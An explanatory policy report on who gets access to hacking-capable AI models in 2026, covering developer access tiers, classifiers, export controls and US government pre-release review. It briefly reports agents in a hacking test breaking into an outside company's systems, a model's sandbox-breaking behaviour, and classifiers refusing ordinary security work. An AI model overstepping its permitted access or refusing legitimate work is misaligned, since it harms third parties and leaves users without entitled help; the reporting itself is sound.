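# Who Gets Access to AI Models That Can Hack, and How Fast Governments Can Update Their View of the Risk

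## Cyber-capable models and how access to them became a public question

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, can find security flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them. Companies and governments want this ability for defence, while criminals and hostile states want it for attacks. At the start of 2026, the companies that build these models set the terms of access largely on their own. By December, the US government had asked for early access to the strongest models, barred foreign nationals from two of them for eighteen days, and signed a safety accord with six companies. Nobody had settled who should make such decisions in future.

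Governments base their cybersecurity rules, deadlines and budgets on risk assumptions, such as how soon attackers will use a newly published flaw. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that such assumptions can go out of date within months. An agency that needs a year to revise a deadline may end up enforcing one that is too late to stop attackers.

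### Flaws, attacks and fixes

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to make it do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used an unreleased model called Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws, and it found a vulnerability that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD is an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for being hard to attack. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the vulnerability let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

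The vulnerability here is the mistake in the code, and an exploit is a connection that triggers it. Until OpenBSD's maintainers learned of the flaw, it was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the people who could fix it don't yet know about and so have had zero days to prepare for. Anthropic told the maintainers, who wrote a patch (a change to the software that removes the vulnerability). But a machine stays open to the attack until its operator installs the patch, and because OpenBSD's code is public, anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the mistake.

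Mythos Preview chained together several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to take an attacker from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine, which is far more serious than crashing it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video. Automated testing tools had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching the problem. Such tools mostly feed inputs to a program and watch for a failure, whereas a language model can also read the code and reason about what would make it fail.

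All three flaws now have patches, so outsiders can check them. In April, outsiders mainly had to take Anthropic's word for its larger figure of thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. For many of the other vulnerabilities, the company published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a text that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing it yet.

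Owners and attackers look for flaws in software the same way. They read the code for a place where the program doesn't check something it should, build an input that reaches that place, and run it to see whether the program fails. The owner needs that last step too, because busy maintainers act sooner on a flaw that somebody has shown to be real. The two differ only in what they do next, when the owner reports the flaw to the maintainers and the attacker keeps quiet and uses the exploit.

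Defenders and attackers can send a model the same request. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone preparing a patch or a break-in. The word "my" doesn't prove ownership, since anyone can copy open-source code into a prompt and claim it as their own.

### Served models and open-weight models

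A developer's options for dealing with this depend on where the model runs. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn a request into a reply. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the files of their strongest models on their own servers or those of cloud companies they work with. Customers send requests through an app or a programming interface and never receive the file, so the developer can put checks between the customer and the model.

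One way to control access is to give users different levels of a model's capability according to who they are and what they have shown, which is called tiered access. OpenAI verifies the identity of people who want to use its models for riskier security work. It later added more tiers, and customers in the highest ones get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it trained further for security tasks.

Developers also control what a served model refuses. They train models to decline plainly malicious requests, such as for help stealing passwords, and they add classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and replies. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered the requests that the classifiers flagged. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

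*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company sorts security requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. Finding vulnerabilities counts as ambiguous, and building a chain of exploits counts as harmful. Fable 5's classifiers block both, along with a margin of requests that are probably innocent. A small group of defenders instead got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted.

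Requests pass through the developer's systems, so the developer can keep records of them. Anthropic stores all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar strength for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company disabled both models that night. It disabled them for every customer, including Americans, because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

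None of these measures is completely reliable. Users look for jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, and these would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour at once.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. This suits a defender who wants to examine private code without sending it to another company. But the developer has no list of users, no record of their requests and no way to recall copies. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but users can remove it with further training.

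Restrictions on served models therefore matter less if open-weight models can do the same things. In February, OpenAI expected many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon. By June, researchers had used open-weight models to reproduce Mythos-style reasoning about vulnerabilities, as Ferren and Nguyen noted in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of commentaries for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

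### The government bodies involved

Six public bodies, four American and two British, appear again and again in the dispute.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence for the United States and helps to protect its most sensitive networks. Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models, the government's label for a model whose cyber capability passes a classified threshold.
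- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues binding directives on the defence of civilian federal systems and advises the operators of critical infrastructure.
- The US Commerce Department administers export controls, including those it applied to Anthropic's models in June.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models and their safeguards.
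- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, that model became the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network.
- The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises British organisations on defence and runs a scheme of basic protections called Cyber Essentials.

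Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June, shaped much of the American division of labour. It put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse in which government and industry coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The Treasury was an unexpected choice, but Ferren suggested that it may be one of the few places with capacity left after deep cuts to the federal cybersecurity workforce.

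### The events of 2026

OpenAI's February vetting programme was a condition of service like those companies routinely impose. In April Anthropic went further and kept a model off the general market. It chose eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and one bank, JPMorganChase. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so a private company in effect decided whose systems would be inspected first.

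Trump's order of 2 June expressly created no licensing requirement for new models, but ten days later his Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models already on sale, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. On 26 June the department restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, though Fortune (2026) found no change in the restrictions on Fable 5. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that, according to DW, included looking for security risks and dealing with them proactively.

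The public knows little about the testing regime that the administration has built since. On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary tests of models' hacking ability were ready. The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not say what the tests measure or how the results would be reported. The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The administration had still not published the framework when CBS News returned to the subject in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

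Companies meanwhile kept setting their own limits. At the start of September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that trusted testers would get the model's strongest cyber capabilities first, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In October, Anthropic moved its Glasswing partners into a three-tier programme that security teams can apply to join.

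The accord that Trump and six companies signed between those two announcements is voluntary. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) says the audits are to be independent.

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced jointly that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. The debate had mostly been about who may use a model, and it now extended to who may know what a model has found. An ordinary patch can't fix these weaknesses because they lie in the underlying mathematics,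 so systems have to move to newer standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted users | OpenAI |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | Anthropic |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | White House |
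| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders | Anthropic |
| 12 to 30 June | Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is in force | Anthropic |
| 22 June | Five Eyes agency heads issue their statement on AI and cyber risk | NSA |
| 3 August | White House declares its testing framework finished and keeps the contents undisclosed | Constantin |
| 29 September | Trump and six AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord | The Straits Times |
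| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI disclose that they have found weaknesses in cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI |

### Four positions and the facts that divide them

One position is that developers should run access tiers themselves, because they know their models best and can adjust the rules quickly. A second is that the government should examine the strongest models before release, and a third is that it should also have legal power to block or recall a model. A fourth gives priority to wide access for defenders, including small organisations that partner lists are unlikely to reach. One party can hold several of these positions. Anthropic, for example, runs access tiers, has promised the government early access for testing, and supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases, although it objected to how the government acted in June.

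Much of the disagreement is about facts. People who differ over how tight the restrictions should be often differ over how much more capable the new models are, particularly whether they can break into well-defended networks or only weak ones. They also disagree about how long a restriction keeps the capability scarce, which depends on how soon rival and open-weight models catch up. A third question is how well defenders use that time. Finding vulnerabilities is often the easy part, as Ferren and Nguyen observed, while school districts and water treatment plants struggle to install patches consistently.

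The remaining questions are how the agencies' warnings turn into working assumptions about risk, and whether the agencies can revise their tests, deadlines and advice as fast as the models improve.

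## The case for access tiers run by the developers

Supporters of developer-run tiers want the companies that serve frontier models to decide who gets a restricted version and who gets a freer one. OpenAI and Anthropic run such programmes and defend them publicly.

Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, described the general idea in *Structured Access* (2022). He proposed that developers let people use a model through an interface the developers control, as an option between publishing the model and keeping it to themselves. The developer has to limit what users can do with the model and stop them from modifying it to remove the limits, so structured access works only for served models.

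The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, applied similar thinking to cybersecurity in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). It proposed "differential access", in which developers would promote access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones and deny access to the most dangerous by default. The institute wanted defenders to have priority for access to even the most dangerous capabilities, so that they could prepare for attackers with similar tools.

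### How OpenAI vets its users

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February because its safeguards kept interrupting honest security work. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

According to Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, an individual applicant sends a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes. An organisation applies once, through an administrator. OpenAI may then ask what security work the applicant does, what they will use the model for and which account will use it. OpenAI weighs the answers along with the risk and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

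A criminal who stole an approved account would also get the reduced safeguards, so OpenAI requires stronger login security. From June, individuals using its most permissive models had to turn on protection against phishing, in which a fake page captures a password. From September, every individual in the programme needed a hardware security key. Organisations choose which employees get the extra access. In OpenAI's current coding app, the usual safeguards apply until the user switches to the reduced ones.

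Approved users may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell their access. OpenAI said in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that it would continue to block credential theft, malware deployment, attacks on third parties, and techniques for hiding inside a hacked system or keeping access to it.

Approval relaxes the classifiers but doesn't change the model's refusal training, so approved users still get refusals for riskier work. OpenAI therefore trains separate versions that refuse less, such as GPT-5.4-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), that version can also examine compiled programs for malware and flaws without their source code.

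In May, OpenAI set out three levels of access to its next model, GPT-5.5. The top level is for penetration testers, who try to break into a system with its owner's permission, and for red teams, who do so while imitating real attackers. The table's last column comes from sample requests OpenAI published.

| Level | Safeguards | Intended work | Writing and using an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (default) | Standard | General office work and programming | Refuses to write it and offers safer checks |
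| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Fewer classifier refusals | Code review, sorting flaws by urgency, malware analysis, writing rules that detect attacks, checking patches | Writes it and tries it on a local test server, but won't run it against a live address |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Most permissive, with stricter verification and account controls | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, confirming that a flaw is exploitable | Prepares the live attack as well |

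The sample request concerned a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. A defender might want a working exploit to test whether a patch fixes the flaw. The default model declined and offered alternatives, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote a vulnerable test server and an exploit, ran both and documented the steps.

OpenAI then asked for the exploit to run a harmless command on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused and suggested ways to check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack, tried it on a test service, broke in and returned the machine's system information.

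Nothing in that second request showed who owned the website. OpenAI was relying on what it already knew about the customer and on monitoring afterwards. It acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have permission.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to make it much better at hacking. The access tiers therefore differed far more in what users were permitted to do than in the models' skill.

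In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme under its Daybreak brand. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds the specialised cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often the company's models carried out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 percent of them with standard safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0 percent.

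Blue approval therefore makes almost no difference for offensive work, where the important decision is who gets Red. But the test included only advanced requests, so it provides little evidence about the code review and malware analysis for which OpenAI recommends Blue.

### Anthropic's split between Mythos and Fable

OpenAI began by loosening the safeguards on models the public could already use, while Anthropic began by withholding a whole model, Mythos Preview, from everyone but its Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for the partners to use the model, mostly to find flaws in important software. By June about 150 organisations had received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

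That month Anthropic split the next version into Mythos 5 for selected defenders and Fable 5 for everyone. Fable 5 users see a notice whenever a cyber request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead, and they get the model's full ability in most other work, such as programming and finance. When Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Fable 5 with the classifiers set to block requests outright, the model made no progress on any test. The tests didn't include attempts to get round the safeguards.

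Anthropic had set the classifiers cautiously so it could release the model sooner, and has since narrowed them. Under Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, any user may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 had blocked. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin around other requests because the new model was better at hacking, and said the classifiers would still block some harmless requests.

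In October Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants it had not picked itself. The current rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, set out three tiers:

- Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether reported flaws are real. Individuals can apply, including bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws.
- Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each.
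- Specialized Access is for teams with permission to attack systems such as power grids, flight controls and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

Anthropic forbids some uses at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working) and the mass destruction of data. For current models, members of Project Glasswing move into Specialized Access without a new review.

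Some customers can use Mythos without joining the programme. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone fixes them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can run Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security.

### Who can use the newest models

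By December 2026, the two companies' rules had become similar in outline. They still treat individual defenders very differently.

| Applicant | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic's 5.2 models |
|---|---|---|
| Any customer | Standard safeguards | Fable 5.2, with penetration testing and exploit writing passed to Opus 4.8 |
| Approved individual | Standard safeguards | Mythos 5.2 with Defense Access |
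| Organisation approved for defensive work | Standard safeguards | Mythos 5.2 with Defense Access |
| Organisation approved for offensive testing | Reduced refusals with Daybreak Red | Mythos 5.2 with Red Team Access |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) said that Daybreak Blue users would get Astra's advanced cyber abilities after the first testers. That has only partly happened. The first Astra model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses Blue users less often only if their organisation also has Red approval. On GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue makes no difference. OpenAI also has a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which requires a separate approval on top of Red.

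Anthropic has gone further in opening access to individuals. An independent researcher with a paid subscription and a passport can now apply to use Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

### Why the developers think they should decide

OpenAI thinks a model's danger depends partly on who uses it and how, so a single rule for the whole model will be too strict for some users or too loose for others. The company wants to check users' identities by clear criteria and automate as much of the process as it can. A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

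A developer is also the first to learn what a new model can do. While Astra was in development, OpenAI concluded from its own tests that the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and planned tighter access before any customer had used the model. An outside body would have needed access to the unfinished model to reach that judgement as early.

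But this argument depends on developers knowing their models better than they do. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to secure its training systems. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

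Developers can also monitor how customers use the models they host, which outsiders who approve a customer once and then leave can't do. A developer can see a customer move from scanning code to breaking into systems to stealing passwords, and OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk.

Both companies make exceptions that weaken this advantage. Some business customers have agreements that the developer won't keep their data. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit these customers' access to its permissive models. It said the same about people who reach the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI sees less of what they do. Anthropic requires data retention by default, but organisations already exempt from retention for its strongest models can use the verification programme without having their data retained.

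Supporters also point to speed, since a developer can change a classifier or an eligibility rule without a new law or public consultation. The record since spring mostly supports them. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber refused too much, and three months later OpenAI released a successor that completed 95.0 percent of its advanced test requests, up from 57.3 percent. In the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company wasn't yet accepting applications from firms that wanted to build security products on its models. It was accepting some by November, when it released Mythos 5.2.

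These changes took weeks or months. Developers can tighten access much faster, as Anthropic's overnight shutdown in June showed. Loosening it takes longer because they have to check that a narrower filter still stops attackers.

### Refusals and vetting

Legitimate researchers complained about Fable 5 almost as soon as it came out. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said it rejected anything even indirectly connected with cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another veteran of the field, found that merely asking for secure code triggered the switch to the weaker model. He suspected that the filter was reacting to keywords. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, describes both complaints.

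OpenAI's customers had similar trouble. Many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models in general, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

The developers reply that they make new safeguards strict at first and relax them as they learn. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1, and by Anthropic's own account the safeguards are just as robust. The drop helps users, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

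The problem returns with stronger models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, and warned that the safeguards might block work with no obvious connection to security. Defenders may therefore have the most trouble using a new model in its first weeks, when the model could find flaws that older ones missed.

Approved users can avoid many of these refusals, but vetting is easier for an established company than for a newcomer. A large bank, for example, will already have on file most of what Anthropic requires from a company whose in-house team applies for Red Team Access. Anthropic asks for evidence of the team's skill and proof of the company's security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. The company must also carry out background checks and control the devices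 its testers use.

Anthropic has made some allowance for smaller firms. A penetration testing company with no industry accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for a year, has at least two certified testers, describes its services publicly and can supply a recent client reference or test report. Those requirements seem reasonable for a small business, though a new one would have to wait until it had been registered for a year. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications in two weeks but says high demand is causing delays.

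Independent researchers have fewer options because neither company lets individuals apply for its offensive tier. OpenAI said in August that approved individuals could have Daybreak Red, but its current rules limit applications to organisations, with a few exceptions for people who already have access. Someone who works alone and writes exploits to prove that flaws are real can get Anthropic's defensive tier, but that tier covers only checking a flaw, not developing an exploit. The developers have a reason to prefer organisations, which are easier to identify and hold responsible, but having an employer is a poor measure of whether someone is honest or skilled.

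Small organisations with no security staff are unlikely to apply to either programme. Developers hope to reach them through the security companies these organisations already pay. Since June, OpenAI has let approved vendors use its trusted-access models in products for their own customers (Axios, *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, 2026). A school district, for example, does not need to go through the vetting itself if it can afford such a vendor.

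### Commercial interests

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell security products and decide who may use their models for security work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. It also reported that the US government was among Astra's first testers and that OpenAI declined to name the other organisations. OpenAI argued in April against deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves, but less than five months later it was privately choosing a small group of testers.

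The developers answer that they don't sell approval. Under OpenAI's rules, a contract or purchase alone can't guarantee access to Daybreak. Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants from each kind of applicant, which makes its decisions easier to predict than the original choice of Glasswing partners. Both policies help protect against open favouritism.

The access criteria still leave much to the companies' judgement. OpenAI's test of whether an applicant can strengthen the wider ecosystem could justify almost any decision, and it would favour firms with many customers. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access. These concerns are sensible, but they require judgements about foreign governments and public agencies that a private company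 has no special authority to make. An applicant that Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application.

The conflict of interest is greatest for other security firms. A firm that wants to sell a code scanner built on Mythos needs Anthropic's approval, but the scanner would compete with Claude Security, which Anthropic can offer to every Enterprise customer. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers give the model their own instructions. This is a sensible safety restriction, because an attacker could become a customer. But an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic refused a particular product to protect the public or its own sales.

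Developers that run access tiers need at least to tell users when they divert a request, as Anthropic does with cyber requests, because defenders who get a poor answer have to know whether the model failed or the developer restricted it. But in June, Anthropic apologised after people discovered that Fable 5 had been silently giving weaker answers to users the company suspected of copying its technology. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Matthew Ferren warned that allied countries won't adopt a model if its developer can quietly reduce its performance.

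Ferren also doubts that developers can keep paying for defenders' access. Anthropic's $100 million and the $10 million in credits that OpenAI offered in February are voluntary, and duties to shareholders may limit such spending by companies that hope to go public. Falling prices ease the problem a little. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (word fragments) that a customer sends and $40 per million that the model returns, well under half the price of Mythos Preview in April.

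Paying customers could also replace the subsidies, and OpenAI evidently expects many of them. But defenders with money would then get the model before the volunteers who maintain much of the open-source code those customers depend on. Ferren wants the government to fund access where it conflicts with profit, and to support testing of widely used open-source projects and industrial control systems that get too little attention.

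## The case for government review before release

OpenAI and Anthropic base their access tiers largely on their own tests of their models. Supporters of government review want a public body to also examine the strongest models before customers can use them. The United States has been building a voluntary system for this since June but has kept most of the rules secret.

### What a government can add

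An intelligence agency knows things about attackers that a company doesn't. The NSA spies on foreign hackers, so it may know which products they are studying and which steps in an attack they can't yet do. If a new model can do one of those steps, it is dangerous even if it scores barely higher than earlier models on public tests. The developer couldn't discover this alone, because it wouldn't know which steps attackers were stuck on.

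A government can also try a model on its own networks. Military and intelligence systems include equipment and software that outsiders are not allowed to inspect. Early access gives the people who run these systems a chance to find and fix flaws before an attacker has a similar model. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to accept part of this argument. When they found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they told the US government before telling the public.

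In his half of Ferren and Nguyen's commentaries, Vinh Nguyen thought AI labs see catastrophic risks everywhere but lack the national security experience to judge which ones call for action. Security officials lack the technical depth to tell a new threat from a familiar one. Only the labs can see what an unreleased model does, so officials need early access to assess it.

These are good reasons to let the government test models, but weaker reasons to let it help choose the first customers. However, officials may know better than a developer which banks or power companies hostile states are targeting.

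Officials will probably want to see powerful models whether or not there are rules for doing so. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, warned that without a settled process the government would get access through back channels, on terms that varied from case to case. They also expected that a White House under pressure after a serious AI-based attack would overreach.

### How Section 3 works

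Section 3 of the White House order of 2 June gave the agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
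3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

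Section 3 states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. It sets no penalty for a developer that doesn't take part, and it doesn't specify what happens if the tests go badly. Nothing in Section 3 would stop a developer that disagreed with the NSA about a model's danger from releasing it.

The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and other journalists described it as ending at the public release. Section 3 does not limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

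### The draft that Trump didn't sign

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. The leaked draft that Frazier and Rozenshtein described had the same voluntary framework, NSA benchmark and disclaimer about licensing, but its review window was 90 days. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the window as at least 90 days before release.

The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he said, according to The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*.

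David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had called him that morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote that Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would become a licensing regime. The industry was divided, since OpenAI reportedly supported the order. Trump's coalition was also divided. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory testing only days before.

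The order Trump signed twelve days later cut the window to 30 days and kept most of the other terms. The shorter window also makes the testers' work more manageable. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, had pointed out that companies recently released six models in three months. At that pace, the government could have had all six under review at once with a 90-day window, compared with about two at a time with 30 days.

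### GPT-5.6

The government carried out its first pre-release review before it had finished the rules. In late June, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science and technology office asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

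The main argument for government review before release is that it lets intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments can use a model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration believed a staggered release of GPT-5.6 would do this.

OpenAI complied on 26 June by releasing the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The education company DeepLearning.AI put the number at about 20 organisations in its article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", arguing that the restriction kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. It said it had agreed because this looked like the surest way to release the model widely within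 weeks.

OpenAI's own test results were less alarming than the government's request might suggest. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, two widely used browser projects, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was below its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The government may have known something that made the model more worrying, or it may have just been cautious. It hasn't published anything that would show which.

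CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. The delay was modest compared with the 90 days that had worried Trump, although officials had also seen the model before the preview.

A source close to the talks told Axios that the administration had approved OpenAI's release. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said the companies alone decide when and how widely to release. The official seems to be right about the law, since the order creates no permit. But the Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had good reason to wonder what would happen if it refused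 to cooperate. However, Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had finished the framework by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. On 4 August officials went through the document with about a dozen companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

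*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cited three sources who said the White House planned to show the framework's details only to participating companies. Smaller labs complained, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported critics' warning that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Unlike its larger rivals, a developer that hasn't seen the rules can't plan a release around them.

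Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the review leaves out open-weight models. This is a large gap because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so testing one beforehand would be more useful than testing a model that its developer can quickly withdraw. But many of the best open-weight models come from China, and their developers are unlikely to hand them to the NSA.

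The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wants access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. There is a practical reason to want this access, since the agency can't tell whether a model is above the threshold until it has tested it, and so has to test some models that turn out to be below.

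The safety accord of 29 September provides for independent audits. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own rules on who gets a cyber-capable model, but measuring how well the model hacks is a separate task. The accord also didn't lead the government to publish the framework.

### The lawsuit over secrecy

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued them. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and companies left out can't find out why. Protect Democracy also feared that undue influence or favouritism could decide who gets early access.

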